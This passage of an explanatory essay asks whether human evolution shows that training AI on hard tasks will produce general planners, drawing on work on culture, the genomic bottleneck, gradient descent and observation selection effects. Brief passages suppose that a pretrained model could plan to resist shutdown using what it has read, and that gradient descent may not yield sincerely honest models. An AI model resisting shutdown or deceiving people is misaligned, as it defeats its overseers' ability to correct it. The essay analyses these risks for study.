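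Orangutans provide some evidence that selection for learning from others also improves individual learning. Wild Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones, so they have had more chances to learn from others. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two species in zoos, where they live under similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own. However, two species are a very small sample, and these two differ in many ways.

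Henrich describes a feedback loop between intelligence and culture. Once there are useful techniques to learn, such as cooking and hunting with special tools, a bigger brain is more beneficial, and bigger brains then support more techniques. On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether humans owe their success to intelligence or to culture, because each evolved in an environment that included the other.

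Archaeological evidence doesn't settle whether individual intelligence or accumulated culture came first. Cultural change became much faster after handaxes disappeared between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, and some researchers think a genetic improvement to the brain was responsible. *The Acheulean handaxe* points out that such an improvement about 100,000 years ago could explain why signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, but not why they then disappear and come back much later. A population that loses a technique hasn't necessarily lost the mental ability to use it, so culture, climate or population size must have affected at least the timing.

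### Generating, selecting and accumulating

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposed a way to combine the two explanations. He argued that open-ended progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating those so that later ideas can build on them. Natural selection does the same with mutations. Byrnes thinks Pope explained how humans generate and pass on ideas but left out selection and accumulation.

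Byrnes's main example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper. They get no new data but come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense. He calls this ability *discernment* and contrasts it with selection by experiment, in which people try something and see whether it works.

The students in the wheel experiment could select the better wheel because a clock showed which was faster. Similarly, when AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, the rules determined who had won. Formal proofs are also easy to select, because software such as Lean can check every step. But humans built most of mathematics before such software existed, and no equivalent exists for running a business or planning a military campaign.

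Discernment is closely related to planning. A person who rejects a bridge design because it looks too weak has predicted an outcome and judged it without building the bridge. Byrnes argues that people need discernment even when they can run experiments, because they must decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Some scientists have learned far more than others from the same amount of measurement. If he is right, individual intelligence is one of the ways culture accumulates.

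Byrnes considers the objection that discernment can't be worth much, because fields without clear experiments, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made little progress. He thinks the objection is partly right but goes too far. Pure mathematics supports his view, since it has advanced for more than two thousand years with very little help from experiment. Religions are a harder case for him, since people have accumulated many incompatible doctrines. Ideas can survive in a culture because they are comforting or easy to remember, and Byrnes's three ingredients don't guarantee that the surviving ideas are accurate.

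### A machine that inherits the culture

Unlike a child, a language model starts out pretrained on much of what humans have written about seal hunting, vitamins and orbital mechanics.

If culture explains most of human generality, a pretrained model should be very broad from the start, roughly as broad as the text it was trained on. Pope therefore expects no sudden jump in generality unless the training data also become broader. He thinks AI could advance quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered useful new data, but he expects people to be able to study both processes as they develop. On this view, Ngo's theorem prover, which is trained only on formal statements, should remain narrow however good it gets.

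If individual planning explains more than accumulated culture does, training on hard problems should add something that wasn't in the text, and a pretrained model should eventually move well beyond what humans know. Even the theorem prover might learn methods that it could apply to other subjects if someone gave it information about them.

Byrnes argues that the outcome depends on whether the machine can select and accumulate ideas as well as generate them. He thought the public models of early 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree. A model could detect a mistake during a conversation, but its permanent knowledge stayed the same. Kulveit makes a similar point about GPT-4, which could follow a new explanation in one chat but not retain it for the next. He concludes that AI systems still learn very inefficiently, so there may be more room for a sudden improvement than Pope believes.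 AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which shows that a machine that starts from human culture can go beyond it. However, software can select the right answers more easily in mathematics than in any other field.

Henrich's model suggests another difference between machines and people. A developer can copy a trained network exactly, which makes α zero. The best skill in the population then never declines, and even a handful of machines could keep improving a technique that would take hundreds of humans to preserve. Exact copying preserves only what is in the network's parameters, so anything a machine learns in a conversation and then forgets is not passed on.

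The cultural explanation makes narrow training look less powerful, since it implies that natural selection alone didn't give humans their breadth. But it offers little reassurance about machines that begin with pretraining. Their pretraining text describes power switches, passwords and the people who work at AI companies, so the model *M* that a planner would need to resist a shutdown is partly in place before any training on hard tasks begins. Such a machine would only have to learn to plan with what it had already read, rather than become general by learning a narrow task like chipping handaxes.

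## How natural selection differs from gradient descent

Language models get their abilities from gradient descent, in pretraining and in later training on hard tasks. The argument's fourth premise is that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.

Both processes improve performance without foresight, and under simple assumptions they move in the same direction. If the network whose single parameter *w* should be 3 starts with *w* at 1, and *w* changes at random by small amounts, with only the changes that reduce the error surviving, *w* moves toward 3 just as it does under gradient descent. With many parameters, and tiny mutations that are equally likely to go in any direction, the surviving mutations still move the parameters, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent. But most of each mutation does nothing to reduce the error. With a billion parameters,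 the average surviving mutation reduces the error only about one forty-thousandth as much as a gradient descent step of the same length.

Natural selection and gradient descent differ in what they change as well as in speed. Natural selection changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for decades, whereas gradient descent changes the parameters of the system that performs the task. The difference in speed alone would leave the premise fairly safe, but the difference in what they change makes it less so.

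### Three ways to match them

CuriousApe11 (2023) asked in the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* why people compare the two at all. Natural selection produced the brain's structure, its starting state and its rules for learning from experience. In machine learning, engineers choose all three, and gradient descent is the learning rule they usually pick.

The argument from human evolution treats evolution as training. Natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, ancestral tasks to training tasks, and an adult human to the finished model. If this comparison is right, humans are an example of narrow training producing a general planner.

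Steven Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, by searching over brain structures and over what the brain finds rewarding. That makes it more like the researchers who write the training code than like gradient descent. Human evolution shows that a blind search can find a learning algorithm that produces planners, but it doesn't show that gradient descent on today's networks is such an algorithm. This is only partly reassuring, because AI researchers are also looking for better algorithms and, unlike evolution, they have foresight.

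A third option is to compare gradient descent with what a brain learns between birth and death. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, but it makes the human example much less striking. A mathematician has usually spent years studying mathematics, so her training included what she is good at. Her ability to prove new theorems still shows some generalization, but far less than going from making handaxes to proving theorems would.

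Another user, faul_sname, combined these ideas, proposing that natural selection adjusts the settings engineers would choose before training, culture adjusts the training data, and individual learning adjusts the mind itself.

How well the first comparison works depends on how much of an adult mind natural selection specified in advance. Byrnes thinks most of it comes from learning within a lifetime. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Steven Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who put more weight on innate structure.

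In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked whether an engineer could give a network the brain's structure and a child's experiences and get a child's morals. Yudkowsky thought not. As evidence of innate structure, he mentioned a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. People do better when the rule is about catching cheats than when it is logically identical but about letters and numbers, and the usual explanation is that humans have a built-in ability to detect cheating. Alexander then realized that he had been conflating evolution with childhood learning. In humans, these happen at different times and use different algorithms, while in AI one algorithm fills both roles.

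Charlie Steiner, who also answered CuriousApe11, pointed out that the best comparison could change. If gradient descent produces a system that is good at learning new tasks, then gradient descent's role is closer to evolution's, and the system's later learning is more like a child's.

### Seven and a half megabytes

The size of the genome limits how much natural selection could have specified. In a rough estimate he gave Alexander, Yudkowsky started with the human genome's 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. He assumed that 90 percent of this is junk and that a tenth of the remaining 75 megabytes is instructions for wiring the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or about one bit for every 1.7 million.

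Both fractions are guesses. The first is reasonable, since *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) cites evidence that less than 15 percent of the human genome is under detectable selection. The paper adds, however, that the rest could hold considerable information, spread thinly over many places. The second fraction could easily be several times too high or too low. But even if the entire genome described only the brain, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

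Small animals have genomes large enough to specify every connection between their neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) compares humans with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A complete table of the worm's connections would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome could hold about 200 million. A table for the human cortex would take at least a million billion bits, 100,000 to a million times more than the human genome can hold.

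Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and one of Shuvaev's co-authors, calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that innate wiring lets animals learn quickly. A genome can specify this wiring despite the bottleneck by storing rules instead of individual connections. For instance, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

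The 7.5-megabyte estimate fits Byrnes's comparison better than the one the argument uses. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A program that trains such a model could plausibly fit in 7.5 megabytes, but the model itself is about 100,000 times larger. Yudkowsky seems to accept this point. He told Alexander that people start with 7.5 megabytes of evolved information and then learn from terabytes of experience, using algorithms that learn faster than evolution or gradient descent.

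### How much selection can learn in a generation

Natural selection also adds information to the genome slowly. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that it can add at most about one bit per generation, if a generation is the time a population takes to double. Suppose each animal produces two young, but there is room for only half of the young to survive. Selection can at most double the share of a favoured trait, by letting only the better half live. That doubling is worth one bit, the same as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

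Actual selection is usually slower. The white hares, with their 10 percent advantage, took 48 generations to go from one in a hundred to half the population. That fiftyfold increase in their share is worth about 5.6 bits, so selection added only about an eighth of a bit per generation.

Robert Worden, a researcher at University College London, derived a similar limit in 1995. If a pair has *N* offspring on average, information about the whole animal can grow by at most log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation. A pair with eight young could gain two bits, which the eyes, immune system, brain and everything else would have to share. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) applies this limit to brains. Animals with brains have gone through perhaps 100 million generations. If the brain gained a tenth of a bit in each, its design contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes,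 which is a sixth of Yudkowsky's figure.

The physicist David MacKay thought sexual reproduction made evolution much faster. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* good or bad bits, and fitness is the number of good ones. In a random population, fitness varies between individuals in proportion to √*G*. Removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount, and mixing the parents' genes restores the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. For a genome with 100 million bits, this allows a gain of around 10,000 bits per generation.

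Worden calls this model absurd because the effects of genes don't simply add up. Many chemical processes in a cell involve several reactions, each needing its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, it doesn't help that the others work well. He also considers a trait that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 percent. If it evolves in ten steps of four bits, each step takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. That comes to 0.03 bits per generation, even before counting the wait for useful mutations.

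Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit, which applies whether or not genes add up. In their formula, the gain per generation is at most

*k* × *N* × *C*,

where *N* is now the size of the population, *k* is 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents, and *C* measures how much individuals differ in fitness. The limit is higher than Kimura's and Worden's by a factor of about *N*. They explain that the older results hold when selection on a gene is so strong that its spread is practically certain. Weak selection on many genes at once is much more efficient, because each death then provides a little evidence about thousands of genes.

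With a population of 10,000 and a *C* of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations could then produce 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. Their result makes it hard to treat Worden's figure as a firm upper limit, though the actual rate may well have been closer to his.

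The difference affects how much of the human brain's design could be new. Brains have grown rapidly for about two million years, or 100,000 generations of 20 years. If the design gained a tenth of a bit per generation, it gained about 1.25 kilobytes in total. If it gained a tenth of Hledík's hypothetical 600 bits per generation, the total is 0.75 megabytes. Worden concludes that people have mostly the same brain design as other primates, with more circuits rather than different ones. This would support Yudkowsky's 2011 claim that there had been no time for major new machinery to evolve, and it fits the evidence that rats can plan.

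Gradient descent gets far more information from each step than natural selection does. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that for every batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a slight change to each of billions or trillions of parameters would have affected the model's predictions. In natural selection, an animal's death doesn't show which of its genes was responsible.

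The number of parameters exaggerates the difference, because a gradient can't contain more information than the text it was computed from. But even if a model already predicts so well that each new token gives it only 2 bits of information, a batch of a million tokens contains 2 million bits. The model won't retain all of them, but natural selection would need more than 3,000 generations to gain that many at Hledík's hypothetical rate, or 2 million generations at one bit per generation.

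### Why a small genome might favour planners

Ngo argued that the bottleneck made humans "more agentic", and Yudkowsky said this seemed indisputable. Ngo started from the fact that children can't inherit their parents' knowledge of the world through their genes. No genome has room for a map of the local valley, so a child needs to be able to explore, remember and work out what leads to what. Those abilities are also useful in a different valley, or in a chemistry laboratory. Ngo thought that if the bottleneck had been looser, individual humans would have been much less capable of doing new things.

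Ngo saw this as another reason to expect AIs that understand more than humans but are less agentic. Gradient descent can store detailed knowledge, such as a map of a particular valley, directly in a model's parameters, so the model has less need for the ability to work out that knowledge itself.

*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) uses a similar idea to predict that species with tighter genetic limits learn more after birth and have brains with reusable modules instead of a separate circuit for each task. Comparisons between species could test these predictions, although a long childhood could have many causes other than genetic limits.

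One reader of the dialogue questioned the bottleneck, commenting that most of the genome is junk. If animals could have benefited from passing on more information, the reader argued, the genome had plenty of room for it, so its size can't have been the limit.

Another reader replied that mutations damage useful genes in every generation, and selection has to keep removing the damaged copies. Junk DNA needs no such maintenance, so its existence doesn't show that a genome could maintain more useful information. The first reader agreed that useful genes need maintenance but thought the amount needed per gene was fixed. A gene has to be beneficial enough to survive its own mutations, and this doesn't get harder when the animal already has 100,000 other useful genes.

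Work by Hledík and colleagues partly supports the first reader. They calculate that, if selection on each gene is weak, a sexually reproducing population could in theory maintain much more information than a typical genome has room for, with little loss of fitness. They also list reasons why real genomes would maintain less, such as genes that interact or sit close together on a chromosome.

Ngo's argument still works without a limit on how much the genome can store, because natural selection is too slow to encode facts that change quickly. As Yudkowsky told Alexander, even a fairly good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through a population. By then the river has moved and the animals that people hunted have gone elsewhere, so an animal that needs such facts has to learn them itself.

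The first reader's second objection concerns gradient descent. When a network has more parameters than it needs, many settings perform equally well, and simple solutions take up more of them. In a network of 20 on-off switches, for example, a solution that depends on 5 switches leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings produce it, while only 32 settings produce a solution that depends on 15. A search that wanders through the settings is therefore much more likely to find the simple solution. If large networks work this way, gradient descent favours compact solutions even without a bottleneck, and Ngo's contrast is weaker than it looks. The reader called this a quick sketch that still needed a proper write-up.

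### Networks with an artificial genome

Several groups have tested how a bottleneck affects a neural network. Zador had wondered whether the genome's limited capacity was "the very thing that makes us so smart", as his laboratory, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, put it. Evolution is too slow for a direct experiment, so Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks with an artificial genome.

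Their genome was itself a small network. Each neuron in a large network had a label made of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole large network, one connection at a time. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, used the small one to generate a new large network, and started again. The aim was to minimize

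*J* = *E*<sub>0</sub> + γ*H*,

where *E*<sub>0</sub> is the error of a newly generated network before any training, *H* is the size of its genome, and γ sets how much size matters.

In the first test, the large network had to recognize handwritten digits. It had about 636,000 parameters and its genome had about 2,000, a 322-fold compression. A newly generated network recognized 94 percent of the digits before training on any, compared with 98 percent for an ordinary trained network and 10 percent for guessing. When the genome was less than a thousandth the size of the network, a new network still got 79 percent right.

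Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that compression would preserve features useful for other tasks. When they trained the digit network on pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started at random. They suspected that both tasks were too simple to require any general knowledge of images.

A harder task gave better results. The researchers compressed a network that sorted colour photographs into categories such as cars and cats, then trained it on photographs of house numbers. The compressed form, or genome, had 92 times fewer parameters than the network but gave as much of a head start as copying the whole network. When they transferred only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the directly copied version. Transferring only the last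 two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

In one test, Shuvaev and colleagues used a simulated cheetah that earned reward for moving forward. Ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back. Networks that had passed through a bottleneck, which compressed them only about fivefold, made it run normally from the start. The researchers then raised gravity by 50 percent. Both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster, because the others had to unlearn tricks that no longer worked.

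This is evidence that a bottleneck can favour solutions that survive a change in conditions, but it is only indirect evidence for Ngo's argument, which predicts better *learners*. On the colour photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level and then improved at the same rate as a random network that had already reached that level. The formula helps to explain this because it rewards low error before training, which favours a genome with useful instincts but not the ability to learn. The method also isn't much like evolution, since it used gradient descent throughout and let each generation pass what it had learned into the genome.

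*Genes in Intelligent Agents* (2023) reports a similar head start. Agents that inherited condensed knowledge from 90 generations of ancestors did better at birth than agents learning from scratch did halfway through their lives.

An earlier experiment was closer to what Ngo had in mind. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, evolved rules for learning instead of connections. Their networks began every life with random connections, which then changed according to the activity of the neurons they joined. In previous work each connection had its own rule, which might have let evolution encode a solution to one particular task in the rules. Palm and colleagues expected that making many connections share a few rules would make the rules more general.

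They trained the networks to control a simulated four-legged walker with four different bodies, then tested them on a fifth with longer front legs. Networks in which each connection had its own learning rule walked an average of 364 units on the new body, while networks that couldn't learn during their lifetimes walked 202, though the results varied widely. When connections had to share rules, the walkers barely moved, even on a body they had trained with. With a different training method, they eventually walked 555 units on the standard body, compared with 928 for networks with individual rules.

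That failure is weak evidence about whether shared rules generalize, because the networks never learned the task. Palm and colleagues think the difficulty was discovering the rules while also deciding which connections should use them. They report that Pedersen and Risi avoided this in 2021 by starting with a separate rule for each connection and repeatedly merging similar ones. This method improved performance in new environments. The result is probably the best experimental support for Ngo's argument, although walking with an altered body is still very different from learning chemistry.

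More recent work has found other benefits of a bottleneck. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a small network to generate connections for a larger one that had to remember up to 40 digits. This method needed far fewer trained parameters than training the larger network directly. Among the smaller networks tested, the generated ones were also more robust to random damage to their connections. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks might also improve generalization, but they didn't test their networks on a new kind of task.

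Studies of compression in ordinary networks have had mixed results. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, trained networks on a growing set of images. To estimate how much information a network had to absorb, they measured its error in predicting each new group of labels before learning it, then subtracted the finished network's error on the same labels. Networks that absorbed less had a smaller gap between their performance on familiar and new images, with correlations of 0.9 or higher, though the new images belonged to the same task. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studied a different kind of compression, in which a network's internal activity retains less information about its input. This compression went with higher accuracy in some networks and lower accuracy in others.

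*Auto-Compressing Networks* (2025) did test transfer, using networks that concentrate computation in fewer layers without explicit pressure to do so. After training on photographs in 100 categories, these networks did better on a similar set with 10 categories than networks that had been forced to compress. So compression sometimes helps with related tasks, and how a network becomes compressed seems to matter as much as whether it is compressed. None of these experiments tested whether a bottleneck causes a network to plan.

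### Shallow patterns

Yudkowsky had told Ngo that GPT-3 consisted of "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns" and was very unlike anything natural selection had built. In *Deep Differences*, he and Soares explain the difference by arguing that natural selection had to fit what it learned into a small genome, so it strongly favoured simple solutions that worked in many situations. Gradient descent has a weaker preference for simplicity and much more room, so it can store enormous numbers of separate patterns.

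Yudkowsky and Soares combine this with a limit on how many operations a model can do in sequence before producing a token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in order, for a total of about 500 steps. Billions of operations can happen in parallel at each step, but a longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the model's output. Their "wild guess" is that the model is mainly a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns that overlap and work together, with some deeper structures. The patterns include skills and ways of acting, not just facts. They thought models from 2024 could imagine and plan to some extent, perhaps as well as a beaver building a dam, but that the human thinking these models remembered was deeper than any new thinking they could do.

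If this considerable concession is right, the most powerful AI training in history had produced something quite different from what natural selection produced, because the two processes differ. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against loose biological analogies on the grounds that gradient descent is so unlike natural selection.

Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect the difference to last. In August 2025 they wrote that the latest models seemed less shallow than those of 2024, which had seemed less shallow than those of 2023. One reason may be that reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering. If each token allows 500 steps, a chain of 1,000 tokens allows 500,000. They thought improvements to the basic models, better training on long reasoning or a new architecture could close the rest of the gap. In a footnote, they add that natural selection can sometimes find deeper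 tricks than gradient descent, because it can change how the whole organism develops, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the parameters of a structure that engineers have fixed.

This account is in tension with the argument about planning. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the bottleneck to explain why some people are sincerely honest. The genome was too small to encode a complete guide to lying, and caring about honesty was simpler to encode. A model trained by gradient descent has room for the guide, so they don't expect it to become sincerely honest. By the same reasoning, if natural selection produced planners because the genome had no room for a long list of responses, gradient descent might never need to produce a planner, because a model has room for the list.

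Their best reply is Yudkowsky's point that the number of entries in a rulebook multiplies with every feature of a situation. If the features are yes-or-no, 7.5 megabytes can hold a complete table for 25 of them. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 100,000 times as much space but can hold a table for only 42. Gradient descent can therefore handle more varied tasks by memorization than natural selection could, but not enormously more.

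Limited storage doesn't guarantee a planner, because many possibilities lie between a complete table of responses and a search through predicted outcomes. Patterns that overlap and combine, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, can cover far more situations than a table of the same size. Limited storage also can't be the only reason people plan. An adult brain could store a great many habits, since it has about 250 times as many synapses as Llama 3.1 405B has parameters.

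Children have little experience. Daw and colleagues' theory of habits suggests that planning is most useful to a learner that has seen little of a situation, which would explain why lightly trained rats plan more than heavily trained ones. A language model reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, so it may gain little from planning in familiar situations. Planning is more clearly useful when training consists of hard problems that seldom repeat, such as new proofs or bugs in unfamiliar programs.

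## How much a single case can show

As far as anyone knows, natural selection has produced only one species that builds rockets. This single case most directly supports the claim that a process without foresight *can* produce a general planner. The conclusion of the argument from human evolution is the stronger prediction that training a machine to be competent at hard tasks *usually will* produce one. Judging that prediction also requires knowing how often similar processes failed to produce a general planner.

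### From possible to likely

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Long before people built airplanes, birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air could fly, and he thought animal intelligence should give engineers similar confidence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such arguments also need the premise that human intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce. Moravec only wanted to show that engineers could build intelligent machines. The argument about planners has to show more, because it predicts what training will produce even if nobody is trying to build a planner.

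An existence proof doesn't show how many attempts were needed. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, at a time when the fastest supercomputer managed 10<sup>16</sup>. The fact that humans exist doesn't rule out that only one planet in a million gets from the first nerve cells to human intelligence, in which case a single success would take about a million times more computing on average.

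### Why people were bound to find a success

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. Under *Hard Intelligence*, only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In both cases, everyone who evolved and can ask which possibility is true lives on a planet where evolution produced such intelligence. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

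Some numbers show how much the effect matters. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that selection for competence at hard tasks usually produces general planners. She thinks a planet like Earth would get a general planner with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. When she takes human evolution into account, the probability of the hypothesis becomes

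(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

But this calculation assumes she could have observed that evolution produced no general planner, and on a planet without one, nobody does the calculation. If she considers only planets where someone can ask the question, the chance of finding that evolution produced a general planner is 1 whether or not the hypothesis is true. Both 0.9 and 0.3 become 1, and the probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.5.

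A reader of the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky raised a related objection about mathematics. Yudkowsky had stressed that people prove theorems with abilities that evolved for other purposes, and the reader asked whether anyone could have observed anything else. Human ancestors were never selected for proving theorems, so they could not have evolved a brain region specially for it, and their descendants had to prove any theorems with abilities they already had. The reader still counted the human case as some support for Yudkowsky, since it shows that one possible design for a mind can both prove theorems and reason about people. It doesn't show that a machine trained only on theorems would have that design.

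Philosophers disagree about how to reason when the observer's own existence is part of the evidence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in separate rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One of them wakes up and wonders how the coin landed. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random member of some group of existing observers, such as all humans. Heads and tails are then equally likely, since she would find herself in a room either way. The *self-indication assumption* adds that she should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

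The same disagreement affects the researcher's calculation. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, she expects 900 to have general planners if her hypothesis is true and 300 if it is false. Under the self-sampling assumption, her probability for the hypothesis stays at 0.5. Under the self-indication assumption, the extra planets count in the hypothesis's favour, and if each has about the same number of observers, her probability returns to 0.75.

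That would rescue the original argument, but self-indication has strange consequences. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false, even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. Because the assumption can override almost any observation, it seems wiser to base a claim about AI on evidence that doesn't depend on it.

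### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find whatever their own ancestors needed. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) says we can argue that an evolutionary step was probable only if it happened off our own ancestral line. Humans could have existed without clever crows, so clever crows are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose the probability that flexible intelligence evolves easily is initially 0.5, and that a second lineage would become intelligent with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't. Finding such a lineage raises the probability that intelligence evolves easily to 0.8.

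Of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the octopus is the most distantly related to humans. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time, reports that cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, can remember where and under what conditions they learned something. They do this without a hippocampus, the brain region mammals rely on for such memories.

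*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes cases like these as unbiased evidence. That is a little too strong, because all these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which evolved in many lineages but always use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The ancestor of octopuses and humans may similarly have had some obscure feature that took extraordinary luck to evolve and later made intelligence possible.

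Recent work suggests that birds and mammals evolved much of their intelligence independently. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits were similar, but they formed at different times, in different orders and in different parts of the brain. Bastienne Zaremba's team found that birds and mammals build similar circuits from different types of neuron. But a third study found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that guides the development of these regions.

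The resulting abilities are also similar. The eight ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* did about as well as Herrmann's apes at comparing quantities and recognizing what an experimenter was trying to do. They were slightly worse at judging causes and worse at keeping track of where food was.

A bird can do well on many tests without having one general ability. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that researchers have often tested species on their own specialities, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and food storage in scrub jays. Many of these skills could be separate adaptations, and no crow has shown anything like human generality. Simple learning might also explain the ravens' apparent planning, so crows are better evidence that flexible behaviour evolves easily than that planning evolves easily.

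### One species with rockets

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought the record of life on Earth showed that high intelligence was very unlikely to evolve. The astronomer Carl Sagan had argued that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart. Animals have more than 28 phyla, or major groups, and he counted intelligence in only one, with octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful second case. Even in that phylum, high intelligence appeared only in a small branch of the primates.

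Sagan answered that bacteria are our ancestors, so some of them did become smart. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, sides with Mayr, arguing that the relevant bacteria are those that separated from the human line and then evolved for some three billion years without becoming intelligent. He also warns against picking a trait because humans have an extreme version of it and then looking for trends in it. A graph of nose length along the elephant's ancestry would rise steadily toward the trunk, but wouldn't show that evolution generally favours long noses.

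Lineweaver doesn't think other intelligent animals add much to the evidence from humans. Birds and humans separated about 310 million years ago, so they share about 92 percent of life's roughly four-billion-year history. Their larger brains evolved through changes to the same inherited genetic switches. This is a serious problem for Sagan, who wanted to predict intelligence on planets where life would share none of that history. It matters less for AI, because neural networks can already learn a great deal without that inheritance. The shared history would matter for AI only if animal brains had inherited something that planning needs and artificial networks lack.

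The base rate also depends on which lineages count. The third premise predicts planners only where tasks are hard and varied and where the benefits of planning outweigh its drawbacks. Bacteria and many animals don't face those conditions. Shulman and Bostrom note, for example, that a short life leaves little time to benefit from learning. If a million lineages produced one rocket builder, but only twenty of them faced the right conditions, the relevant rate is one in twenty rather than one in a million.

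An AI developer who rewards competence directly and pays for the computing is more like the twenty lineages than the million, but there is no agreed list of those twenty. Choosing lineages because they turned out to be intelligent would be circular, so the list would have to depend on how the animals live. A reasonable list might include long-lived animals with varied diets and complicated social lives. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* reports that elephants, whales and certain birds independently evolved mental and social traits very like those of apes, while human-type intelligence arose late and only once. Selection under the right conditions therefore seems to produce flexible animals fairly often but has produced general planners far more rarely.

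Even so, a single occurrence needn't mean that general planners are hard to evolve. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) describe how an evolutionary step can prevent its own repetition. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Humans may have done something similar by taking over the niche of the dominant tool user, and they may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, it will usually be the only one, however easily intelligence evolves.

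In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations of the gap between humans and other clever animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the level of crows and octopuses. There may instead be a hard step between those animals and humans. Or the wormlike ancestor they share may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. A hard step would weaken the argument about AI most, since training could then produce machines as flexible as crows without producing general planners.

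### Picking locks against the clock

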